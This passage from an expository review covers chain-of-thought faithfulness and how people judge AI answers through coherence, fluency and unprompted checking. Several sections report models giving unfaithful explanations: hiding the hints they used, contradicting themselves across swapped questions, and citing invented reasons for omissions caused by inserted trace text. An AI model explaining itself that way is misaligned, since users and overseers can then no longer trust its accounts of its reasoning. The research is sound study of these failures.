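Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result in odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are 70 to 30, or 2.33 to 1. Coherent reasons are 98/75 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, so finding them multiplies the odds by 1.31. Finding incoherent reasons multiplies the odds by 2/25, or 0.08.

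Passing changes the estimate much less than failing does because most answers pass. The chances that an answer is right after a pass and after a fail, weighted by how often each result occurs, must average to the original 70%, so a result that occurs 91% of the time can't move the estimate far. Even if every right answer passed, only about 77% of passing answers would be right.

This reader is quite good at telling right answers from wrong ones. She flags 25% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.4, roughly twice that of the people who judged their own disguised arguments in the laziness experiments. She still learns little when an answer passes her check, because three quarters of the wrong answers contain no incoherence.

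Real readers also miss some incoherences. If the reader notices only 40% of them, she catches 30 of the 75 in wrong answers and five or six of the 14 in right ones. An answer that passes then has a 72% chance of being right, barely more than before she read it. An answer she rejects has a 16% chance of being right, the same as if she had caught every incoherence, as long as she misses them equally often in right and wrong answers.

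If the model is right 95% of the time and the rates of coherence are the same, an answer that passes the check has a 96% chance of being right, and one that fails has a 60% chance. Most answers that fail are still right, as were most of those Vera flagged when errors were rare, so it makes more sense to look up the answer after finding a contradiction than to assume the opposite.

### Whether a trace records how the model got its answer

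A defender of the coherence check could object that this argument treats the reasons as testimony, when a reasoning trace might instead record how the model reached its answer. If it does, a reader who finds every step sound has learned that the process was sound, which would be much stronger evidence for the answer than agreement among claims.

The argument holds only if traces are faithful, meaning that they report what led the model to its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the question influences the answer through the trace. In unfaithful reasoning, a shortcut from question to answer bypasses the trace, which can look plausible, or even match the answer, without having produced it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) separates two kinds of failure: steps that rationalize an answer the model had already chosen, and steps that look coherent but have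 no causal connection to the question or the answer.

In the classic test of whether a reasoning trace is faithful, a researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace would mention it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models at the time often left such influences out of their explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a result in which reordering multiple-choice options reduced accuracy by up to 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the order.

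Chen and colleagues (2025) gave hints to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long trace before answering. The rate at which these models mentioned a hint they had used was often below 20%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which reviews this work, still considers reasoning models more faithful than other models.

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. They asked each of 15 models every question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if a model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type.

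The rates varied widely:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 0.04% |

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and answered no. When the places were swapped, it didn't mention hemispheres, argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no again. In other pairs of questions, models gave different release dates for the same film. A user who asks only one question from a pair sees a passable argument and has no second answer to compare it with.

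Arcuschin and colleagues consider another explanation, which they can't rule out. Changing the order of the names might change which facts a model recalls, and reasoning from those facts might actually produce the different answer. As evidence against this, they found that a model's lean towards yes or no can be partly predicted from its internal state before it starts to reason.

The low rates for the better reasoning models give the notebook view some support, but this test can only detect shortcuts that produce contradictory answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a subtler failure, in which a trace gives no false reason but leaves out so much that nobody could have predicted the model's choice from it.

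### When the model settles on its answer

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answer comes before its reasoning. They interrupted the model after each sentence of its trace and made it answer immediately. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

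Most of the reasoning appeared to have no effect on the answer, but this method can miss some effects because it records only which answer the model favours most. If reasoning moved a model from slightly favouring C to being nearly certain of C, the method would count the answer as unchanged. The average also includes tasks in which the model only had to choose a software tool, where it hardly ever changed its answer. On multiple-choice questions, the answer changed about half the time.

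Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used a finer measure. They had small Qwen3 models solve mathematics problems, then restarted each trace 50 times from every step to see how often the model reached the same answer. A step matters if including it changes that share. In one trace, a sentence about a possible error in the problem setup made no difference, but a later, very similar sentence about a possible error in the coordinates of point A raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

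Their results differ for right and wrong answers. When the smallest model reasoned at length, 61% of its attempts were already more likely than not, at the first step, to end in the right answer, so the model didn't discover the answer through the rest of the trace in those cases. Wrong answers mostly emerged during the reasoning. The models were already heading to their wrong answer from the start in only 1–3% of cases without extended reasoning, and 12% with it. On the hardest problems, nearly every trace had at least one step that mattered.

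This is fairly good news for someone looking for errors, since the trace of a wrong answer usually contains the steps that led to it. But those steps are hard to find. Du and colleagues asked AI judges to pick out the important steps from the text, and even the better judges fell far short of what was possible. A model they trained for the task did well on wrong answers but poorly on right ones, and a reader doesn't know in advance which kind she has.

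Traces clearly can influence answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three open models questions with a predictable item in the answer. For example, when asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, the models almost always included Einstein. The researchers inserted instructions into the traces to leave the item out, with either a plausible reason (pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name) or an extreme one (hatred of humans). They then asked the models why they hadn't mentioned the item.

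| Model | Lists with the item, no insertion | With a plausible reason inserted | With an extreme reason inserted | Explanations that gave the plausible reason | Explanations that gave the extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The models usually followed the inserted text and then gave a different explanation for the omission, for example that they had aimed for a diversity of fields. The figures in the last two columns may be somewhat too low, because the count seems to include lists that still contained the item and so had no omission to explain. Even so, the gap is large for the extreme reasons. A trace can shape an answer that the model later explains differently, and most users see only the explanation or a summary.

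### How people read a trace

Even a faithful trace is useful as a record only if people can read it correctly. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with 80 people with university degrees. They used 30 traces in which DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B solved simple arithmetic problems correctly. For each of 50 questions, participants saw a sentence from a trace and chose which of four earlier sentences had caused it. The correct answer was the sentence whose removal changed what the model wrote.

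Participants chose the right sentence 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%, and nobody got more than 48%. They did better with R1's traces (38%) than with Qwen3's (21%). Education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no detectable difference. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right 40% of the time.

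One of the questions may help explain the low scores. In it, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the sentence to explain was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model began its next sentence differently. An earlier sentence that repeats the figures from the problem seems the more obvious cause. The effect is a real causal one, but it has more to do with how the model arranged its text than with the logic of the solution. Someone could follow the arithmetic perfectly and still do no better than chance on this test. The results are evidence against reading a trace as a history of the model's process, but they provide little evidence about whether people can check its steps.

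A reasoning trace can help a model without being a readable history of how it reached its answer. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, she can read the board and add one word. She would write down whatever she needed to continue, such as an intermediate result or a private abbreviation, and leave out the thinking in between. A visitor could easily misread the board even though it served its purpose. The analogy illustrates this possibility but doesn't show how often real traces mislead people.

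People also seem to prefer texts that are further from the model's process. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people rate four kinds of reasoning for the same answers, 25 people per kind. People gave R1's own traces 3.46 out of 5 for whether they understood the reasoning the model had followed. Summaries by a second model, GPT-4o-mini, got 4.55, and its explanations got 4.27.

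The fourth kind came from a simple program that picked out the relevant facts, with no language model involved. It scored highest, 4.86, on whether the reasoning helped people understand why the model reached its conclusion. So people's sense that they understand a model's process is poor evidence that they have seen it.

### When it matters how the model got there

A reader may have no reason to care whether a trace is faithful, because a proof is valid however its author found it. A model might answer yes to the marriage puzzle because it has seen the puzzle before, and only then write out the proof. The trace would be unfaithful, but the argument would still prove the answer.

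A reader who can follow the mathematics can reject a bad proof without knowing anything about how the model produced it. On hard mathematics problems, Arcuschin and colleagues found traces in which a model used a plainly illogical step, not marked as such, to reach the correct answer. When they showed the same model the step separately, it classified the step as illogical.

A faithful trace also doesn't show that an answer is right. A model that actually reasons from the false premise that a Go board has 64 squares can report that reasoning accurately and still get the wrong number. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association between faithfulness and correctness across the models and datasets it examined.

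Faithfulness matters most when the reader can't test the claims herself. Suppose she asks whether a clause in her lease is enforceable, and the assistant lists several legal considerations and concludes that it is. If she can't verify the considerations or judge how much weight each deserves, she has to rely on the assistant's judgment, so she needs to know how it reached its conclusion.

Suppose she thinks the clause is as likely to be enforceable as not. She then tells the assistant that a friend, who is right about such things 80% of the time, thinks it is enforceable, and the assistant agrees. If the assistant is equally reliable and reached its view independently, the two opinions together make it 94% likely that the clause is enforceable. If the assistant just followed the friend, as models often follow a hint, the probability is still 80%. The legal reasons could be equally coherent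 in both cases, and if they don't mention the friend's opinion, she can't tell which case she is in.

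## How ease of reading passes for truth

The calculations above assume that a reader who accepts an answer has checked it for contradictions. She may instead have just noticed that it was easy to read, which is quicker. Psychologists call this ease fluency. In *Relative Processing Fluency*, Wänke and Hansen (2015) describe it as the experienced ease of processing information and say that it affects many judgments, including whether something is true.

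### Telling fluency from coherence, familiarity and confidence

Fluency depends on how a reader experiences a text, so it can change while the content stays the same. People easily confuse it with three other things, and an invented answer about a library shows the differences.

| What changes | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The library opened in 1950. It closed in 1990, after 40 years. |
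| Fluency | The same sentences in pale grey letters |
| Coherence | The library opened in 1950. It closed in 1990, after 60 years. |
| Familiarity | The original sentences, which she also read last week |
| Stated confidence | The original sentences, followed by "I'm certain of this." |

The "60 years" version is the only one with a mistake that a reader can find in the text, and it is as easy to read as the original. A reader who judges by ease will accept it, but subtracting 1950 from 1990 reveals the mistake. Pale letters make the answer harder to read but no less likely to be true. Familiarity is the hardest of the four to change on its own, because people find a text easier to read the second time. Stated confidence is the writer's claim about the answer, and it helps a reader judge the answer only if the writer is right more often when certain.

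A text whose sentences fit together is usually easier to follow, so a feeling of ease is some evidence that the text is coherent. But clear type, simple words and having read the text before can produce the same feeling, and the reader may not know what caused it.

### Experiments on repetition, colour and rhyme

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave students 60 plausible statements about subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale how certain they were that each was true or false. One was that basketball became an Olympic sport in 1925. The students did this three times, two weeks apart, and some of the statements appeared every time. The average rating of these repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of the others stayed level. Ratings rose for both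 true and false repeated statements.

Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect. The largest review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a typical repeated statement gets a higher rating than about 64% of new ones. The effect varied a lot from study to study, depending partly on the type of statement and on what people were told to do when they first read it. An earlier review of 51 studies (Dechêne and colleagues, 2010) estimated the difference between repeated and new statements at 0.50 standard deviations.

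Repetition raises belief in both true and false statements, so it mostly makes people readier to accept what they read and does little to help them tell true from false. Suppose a reader flags 50% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well she tells them apart) of 1. If ease of reading makes every answer seem truer by 0.37 standard deviations, she will flag only 36% of the wrong answers and 9% of the right ones. Her d′ is still 1, but she misses more wrong answers.

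Repeating a statement makes it easier to read, but people may also remember having seen it. *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) therefore varied ease of reading without repetition. The researchers showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which stood out well, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which stood out less. Students judged the less visible statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the highly visible ones more often than that.

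Reber and Schwarz suggested that people mistake ease for familiarity. A statement that is easy to read feels like one they have come across before, so they judge it to be probably true. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015) cites some support for this. In a 1979 experiment by Bacon, people rated statements as truer when they thought they had seen them before, whether or not they had. The paper also cites McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), who found that people think a statement is more likely to be true if it rhymes.

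The evidence for colour is much weaker than the evidence for repetition. Silva and colleagues put the effect in Reber and Schwarz's experiment at only 0.13 standard deviations, while later studies of colour contrast reported effects from 0.51 to 1.65. In *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* (2025), Aktepe and Heck tried to replicate one of these later studies in two online experiments. People read the high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them. After combining their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

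This doesn't show that only repetition matters. An anonymous reviewer of Ye and colleagues' paper points out in the published *Peer Review File* (2026) that comparing repetition with colour requires versions of each that make reading easier by the same amount, and that studies haven't matched them this way. For the same reason, nobody can tell from these experiments how much good prose adds to belief in an AI answer. Clear sentences and a logical order probably affect ease of reading more than letter colour does, but they also change what the reader understands.

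### Whether knowledge protects people

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made false statements, such as that a sari is the short plaid skirt worn by Scots, more believable even to people who could correctly name the skirt when asked. They call this knowledge neglect. The finding challenged psychologists' long-held assumption that people judge truth by ease of reading only when they don't know the answer.

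They also compared two models of how people judge whether a statement is true. In the knowledge-first model, a person searches her memory first, and relies on how easy the statement feels, or guesses, only if she finds nothing relevant. In the fluency-first model, she accepts the statement if it feels easy, and searches her memory only if it doesn't. The fluency-first model fitted their results better.

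*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this comparison because Fazio's knowledge-first model assumed that people retrieve what they know equally well for true and false statements. "Desert animals often sleep during the day" matches what a person has stored in memory, but "desert animals often sleep during the night" doesn't, so the false version is worse at reminding them of what they know. When the model was changed to allow for this, the two models did about equally well on seven existing datasets.

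A new experiment with 198 people then supported the knowledge-first model. Repetition raised belief in true statements by 0.37 standard deviations, in plausible false ones by 0.25, and in wildly implausible ones by 0.17. If people judged by ease first, obvious falsehoods should have gained about as much as the other statements. The second experiment, with 126 students, gave less clear results. Each student saw a useful fact before half of the statements and an irrelevant one before the other half. For the claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, the useful fact was "Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not". The useful facts made students much better at telling true from false, but didn't shrink the effect of repetition. Neither model fitted these results well, though the knowledge-first one came closer.

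The two models make the same prediction for a lay reader with no relevant knowledge. She will rely on ease of reading even if she searches her memory first, because the search will find nothing. Trying harder may not help much. According to the British Psychological Society, considering whether a statement is accurate when first reading it protects people against the effect of later repetition only if they already know enough to judge it. It worked for a statement about the planet closest to the sun, but not for the false claim that Garfield was the twenty-first US president.

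### An explanation based on memory

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* explains its results with a different account of the repetition effect, which Unkelbach and Rom proposed in 2017. On this account, a statement activates related items in memory, called references, and seems true if there are many of them and they agree with one another. Reading that the first Olympic basketball tournament was in 1925 leaves linked traces of basketball, the Olympics and the date. When the person reads the statement again, those traces are already there and agree with one another. Repetition adds less to the apparent truth of an absurd statement, because its references conflict with the rest of what the person knows.

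This makes the illusory truth effect a kind of coherence check in which people compare a statement with memories left by reading that same statement earlier. If this account is right, an AI's explanation might work in the same way. Suppose again that the wrong answer to the rice puzzle gave the Go board the 64 squares of a chessboard. By the time a reader reaches the number of grains on the last square, she has read the false board size and followed 63 doublings, all of which agree with the answer. She may then find the answer credible because it matches several things in her memory, although all of them came from the same text. No experiment described here has tested this with AI explanations, where the gap between readings would be seconds rather than the minutes or weeks used in studies of the effect.

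The two accounts suggest somewhat different remedies. If ease is the problem, a plainer or clumsier answer should be less persuasive. If matching references are the problem, rewriting the answer will do little as long as the explanation stays, and the reader needs facts from elsewhere that might conflict with that explanation.

### Why ease is often a sound cue

Several psychologists, including Reber and Unkelbach in a 2010 paper, have defended believing things because they are easy to process. As Silva and colleagues summarise the argument, people mostly say what they believe to be true, so most of what anyone hears repeatedly is true. There are also many false versions of a fact and only one true version, so any particular false version should come up less often.

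Repetition can be evidence that a statement is true, just as agreement among witnesses can, but not if the later speakers are copying the first. In an illusory-truth experiment, the researcher repeats statements whether or not they are true, so the repetition is no evidence of truth.

*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* turns this defence into a formal model. In the model, believing repeated statements more strongly makes beliefs more accurate overall if the source usually tells the truth. It still causes some errors, and on this view the experiments have recorded only those errors.

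The defence of repetition doesn't necessarily apply to other kinds of ease. An anonymous reviewer of Ye and colleagues' paper defends fluency more generally, as a valid sign that a claim is coherent, fits what one knows or is widely accepted. But the reviewer thinks people don't notice where the ease comes from, so they treat ease from a readable font as if it came from one of these qualities.

Some invented numbers illustrate Maynard's point that fluent writing is informative in a person but not in a machine. Suppose 70% of the explanations a reader gets from other people are right, and that 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones read smoothly. A smooth explanation then has a 78% chance of being right, and a clumsy one a 37% chance. Now suppose a language model is also right 70% of the time but writes all its explanations smoothly. A smooth explanation from the model has a 70% chance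 of being right, the same as before the reader saw how it was written. If she judges it as she would a person's, she will put the chance at 78%, and she will no longer have clumsy writing as a sign that an explanation may be wrong.

Readers who trust smooth answers make fewer mistakes when the model is better, but only because the model is right more often. If it is right 95% of the time, a reader who believes every smooth answer will also be right 95% of the time, but the smoothness doesn't help her find the other 5%.

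Ease of reading depends partly on whether the answer is true, at least for readers who know the subject. Silva and colleagues cite evidence that people respond faster to true statements than to false ones. A chemist might slow down at a false claim about a reaction, even a well-phrased one, because it conflicts with what she knows. A lay reader knows less that could conflict with the claim, so how easily she reads it depends mostly on the writing.

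### Whether people can learn to distrust ease

Feedback can change how people interpret ease of reading. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach, participants judged simple statements whose truth was obvious, and the computer told them after each one whether they were correct. All the true statements were hard to read and all the false ones were easy to read. When participants then judged obscure statements without feedback, they were more likely to believe the ones that were hard to read.

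Silva and colleagues repeated this training with 45 students. For some, the false statements were in strong colours, and for others they were ones the students had already read. The students had more trouble learning to link repetition with falsehood than learning to link strong colours with it. Silva and colleagues had expected this, because a lifetime of experience links repetition with truth, and a short training session may not undo that link. In a second experiment, people who had learned to distrust strong colours didn't become more suspicious of repeated statements.

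An AI user is in a worse position to learn. She finds out that an answer was wrong only if she looks it up or something goes wrong later, and the right answers read just as smoothly as the wrong ones. Experience could teach her at most that a chatbot's smooth writing doesn't indicate whether its answer is right. Maynard's suggestion that people will come to discount fluent AI text requires them to learn only this, but none of these experiments trained people on a cue that was unrelated to the right answer.

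People may also get used to ease of reading. The anonymous reviewer notes that the illusory truth effect is larger when people judge a mixture of repeated and new statements than when all of them are repeated. This suggests that the effect depends on how easy a statement is compared with those around it. If so, ease may matter less to someone who reads one polished answer after another than to someone who compares a chatbot's answer with an awkwardly written web page. But Aktepe and Heck found no effect of sudden changes in colour contrast, which should have worked in the same way.

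### One sentence about certainty

*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond when a model's reasoning includes a single comment about its own certainty. The 68 online participants, all with a university degree, each typed in six factual questions, read the model's answers and reasoning, and accepted or rejected each answer. A third of the explanations ended with a sentence such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question," another third expressed some hesitation, and the rest included no such comment. Half of the explanations were sound and half contained a deliberate flaw.

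| | Answers accepted | Trust in the information, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model says it is uncertain | 84% | 3.75 |
| No comment | 91% | 3.97 |
| Model says it is certain | 96% | 4.14 |
| Flawed explanation | 86% | 3.81 |
| Sound explanation | 94% | 4.09 |

Replacing a hesitant sentence with a confident one changed acceptance by 12 percentage points, or about 16 of the 136 decisions made with each kind of sentence. The difference between a flawed and a sound explanation was smaller, at 8 points. Sun and colleagues added the sentences regardless of whether the explanation was sound, so relying on them did not help participants. Outside an experiment, relying on them would make sense if confident sentences appeared mainly with correct answers.

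The 86% figure doesn't measure how often people fall for wrong answers, because Sun and colleagues varied the explanation, the comment on certainty and the way the explanation appeared on the screen, but not whether the answer was right. For example, one question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the model correctly answered no under both explanations. The sound explanation was that Miami is in Florida. The flawed one was that Miami is in California but on the Atlantic, and therefore not on the West Coast. A person who accepted the answer despite the flawed explanation was right, while a person who rejected it had noticed a real flaw but drawn the wrong conclusion. The results show that people respond somewhat to flaws in reasoning, but not how often this leads them to reject a wrong answer.

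The third thing they varied was how they presented the explanation. Some participants saw it at once, some after a short delay, and some only if they clicked a button. This made no significant difference, but with about 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

Several people said they had checked the reasoning step by step when asked how seeing it had affected them. One said, "It made me trust the answer more because I could follow the logic." This person may have checked that the reasoning was coherent or may simply have found it easy to follow, and may not have known which. Another became wary because the answer seemed right but the reasoning didn't match it. This person was reacting to incoherence, which in this experiment would have meant trusting a correct answer less.

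### The length of an answer

A longer explanation gives a reader more to check, but it also takes more effort to read and can make the important step harder to find. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared explanations of different lengths in an experiment where some of the answers were wrong. They gave 24 professionals 15 problems adapted from the Watson-Glaser test of critical thinking, each with an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion by GPT-5. One problem was whether a statement about free speech in modern democracies assumes that free speech hasn't always been important to democracy. GPT-5 explained that the statement has nothing to do with history and concluded that it doesn't make this assumption.

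Eight of the 15 outputs were correct. In the other seven, Friedman and colleagues had changed the conclusion and left the analysis alone, so the reasoning no longer supported the answer. Participants decided whether each output was correct and didn't have to solve the problems themselves. The table gives the percentages that Friedman and colleagues estimated with a statistical model, and the d′ calculated from them. The brackets show the 95% range for wrong outputs.

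| Length | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 29% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 19% | 1.0 |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 21% | 0.3 |

People did no better than chance on the short outputs. They did best on the medium-length ones, as Friedman and colleagues had predicted, but this is weak evidence for an ideal length. Each problem came with an output of only one length, so the medium-length outputs may have been paired with easier problems. Only seven outputs were wrong, spread over three lengths, so one obvious mistake could have produced the peak. The outputs also ranged only from 42 to 150 words, so even the longest were only a paragraph or two.

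The low rejection rates matter more than the differences between them. In the wrong outputs, the conclusion contradicted the analysis right above it, which a coherence check should catch, and the participants knew they were supposed to judge correctness. They still accepted about half of the wrong outputs at the best length and around seven in ten at the others. Critical-thinking problems are hard to follow, and some people may have trusted a clear conclusion over an analysis they only half understood.

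### When more reasons make people suspicious

Long justifications don't always persuade. If a friend mentions that she ordered takeaway and then lists four reasons why this was a good decision, you may wonder why she is defending it. Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues offer an explanation in *The lady doth protest too much!* Giving reasons takes effort, so a sensible speaker saves them for claims she expects the listener to doubt. A listener who knows this can infer from unnecessary reasons that there is something to doubt. In principle, this inference could lower his confidence in the claim more than the reasons raise it, so he would have been easier to convince without them.

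They tested this with 60 people, who read text conversations in which one character told another about something she had done. The action was either trivial, such as ordering food, or important, such as moving to a new apartment, and she gave either four reasons for it or none. Participants rated how favourably she had expected him to feel about it and how favourably he would feel now.

For trivial actions, the reasons made participants think that she had expected more disapproval, but didn't change how favourably they thought he would end up feeling. For important actions, the reasons raised that rating. So the unnecessary reasons aroused some suspicion about why the speaker gave them and failed to persuade, but they never made people think worse of the action than giving no reasons did. Pulapura and colleagues suggest that the evidence in the reasons and the suspicion they caused may have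 cancelled each other out. They add that the best number of reasons could lie between none and four, which their experiment couldn't detect.

Even this mild suspicion may not carry over to AI answers. It depends on the listener's belief that giving reasons takes the speaker effort, and a chatbot explains nearly everything at length without being asked. Pulapura and colleagues mention that people expect a speaker who is always talkative to say more than necessary. A user who expects the same of a chatbot won't wonder why it gave four reasons for a simple answer. The reasons may then be as persuasive as they would be for an important decision, where participants thought giving them was normal.

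## Whether people check when nobody asks them to

In most of the experiments so far, researchers asked people to judge whether an answer or an argument was right. Nobody asks chatbot users to do this, so how many wrong answers they catch depends on their willingness to check as well as their ability to find errors. A reader who checks a fifth of the answers and finds every error in them catches 20% of wrong answers, the same share as a reader who checks every answer but notices only one error in five. A reward for accuracy could help the first reader a lot by getting her to check more, but the second already checks everything.

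### Following an assistant that is often wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers, similar to the bat-and-ball problem. Most participants could choose to consult an assistant running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short rationale each time. The pooled analysis of their three experiments covers 1,372 people.

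In the first experiment, people consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 80% of the time. That figure overstates its influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer without it. People who had no assistant solved 46% of the puzzles, while people with one solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. These figures include puzzles on which people never consulted it. If the assistant made a difference only when people consulted it, its wrong advice lowered their chance of solving a puzzle by about 27 percentage points.

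Having the assistant still helped slightly overall, since the average of 71% and 32% is a little above 46%. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and they accept that it can be sensible when the AI is more reliable than the user. But people would have got 73% right if they had followed all the correct advice, ignored all the wrong advice, and solved the puzzles that came with wrong advice at the usual 46% rate.

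People with the assistant also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it. Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not detectably less confident.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. In the table, an answer that differs from the assistant's counts as flagging its advice, and the d′ values are calculated from the flagging rates.

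| Experiment | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 7% | 0.6 |
| Second, no time limit | 25% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 28% | 33% | −0.1 |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 20% | 12% | 0.3 |
| Third, reward and feedback | 42% | 8% | 1.2 |

(People who ran out of time in the second experiment probably count as having rejected the advice, which would make the third row look worse than it should.)

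With reward and feedback, people rejected more of the wrong advice and less of the correct advice, so they became better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Both groups got the same puzzles, which suggests the unrewarded group could have caught more errors than it did. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. People may have learned from the feedback that the assistant was often wrong, which would have given them a reason to check.

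Even with more effort, the rewarded group solved only 46% of the puzzles on which the assistant was set to be wrong, compared with 64% of those they faced without it. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed hard thinking, were less likely to follow it.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

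A person who can't check an answer can still decline to rely on it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how often people do this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that almost always got these questions wrong.

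In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people with it. The result was similar when the advice appeared automatically. In the experiments without a reward for accuracy, people with the AI answered correctly 9% of the time, compared with 28% for people without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 76 out of 100 for people with the AI and 30 for people without it.

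Some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the third experiment, which reminded people of these stakes before every question, the stakes raised the share of "I don't know" or equivalent responses from 2% to 8% with the AI and from 32% to 41% without it. The stakes also led people with access to the AI to consult it less often and answer correctly more often. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment but not their ability to do so.

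They also argue that relying on the AI can't have been sensible delegation because its advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. With these stakes, answering pays if the chance of being right is above 50%, so anyone who thought the AI was right 70% of the time could expect to gain 4 cents per question by following it. In the second experiment, people with the AI lost about 6 cents per question and those without it lost about 1 cent, so both groups would have done better by declining every question.

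The experiments clearly show that people accept answers they can't verify when they might otherwise say they don't know. The experiments show less about whether people check reasoning, because the researchers told the model to answer briefly and no argument could have shown what colour a turtle was.

Neither set of experiments measured how often people question an assistant in daily life. Conversation logs record the objections users type, but not how often they reread an answer or look something up in another window. Researchers can ask about those steps in surveys, but the results depend on what people remember and report. If Levine's truth-default theory is right, people never check most answers, because nothing about them arouses suspicion.

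### When a check is worth its cost

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, though not necessarily consciously. They therefore don't see accepting wrong answers as an unavoidable bias.

In one experiment, participants solved mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall. People who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions in large mazes, which took much more effort to solve, but there was no clear difference in small and medium-sized ones.

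Other versions changed the effort of checking or the reward directly. People accepted more wrong suggestions when the route appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right") than when it was highlighted, and the list was no better than having no explanation. When the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze also made people accept fewer wrong suggestions. These results fit the idea that people choose whether to check, but anyone can recognise that a route through a wall is wrong. Making an explanation easier to read may not help readers who lack the knowledge to spot its errors.

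A simple formula makes the trade-off more precise. A check pays on average when:

p × q × L > c

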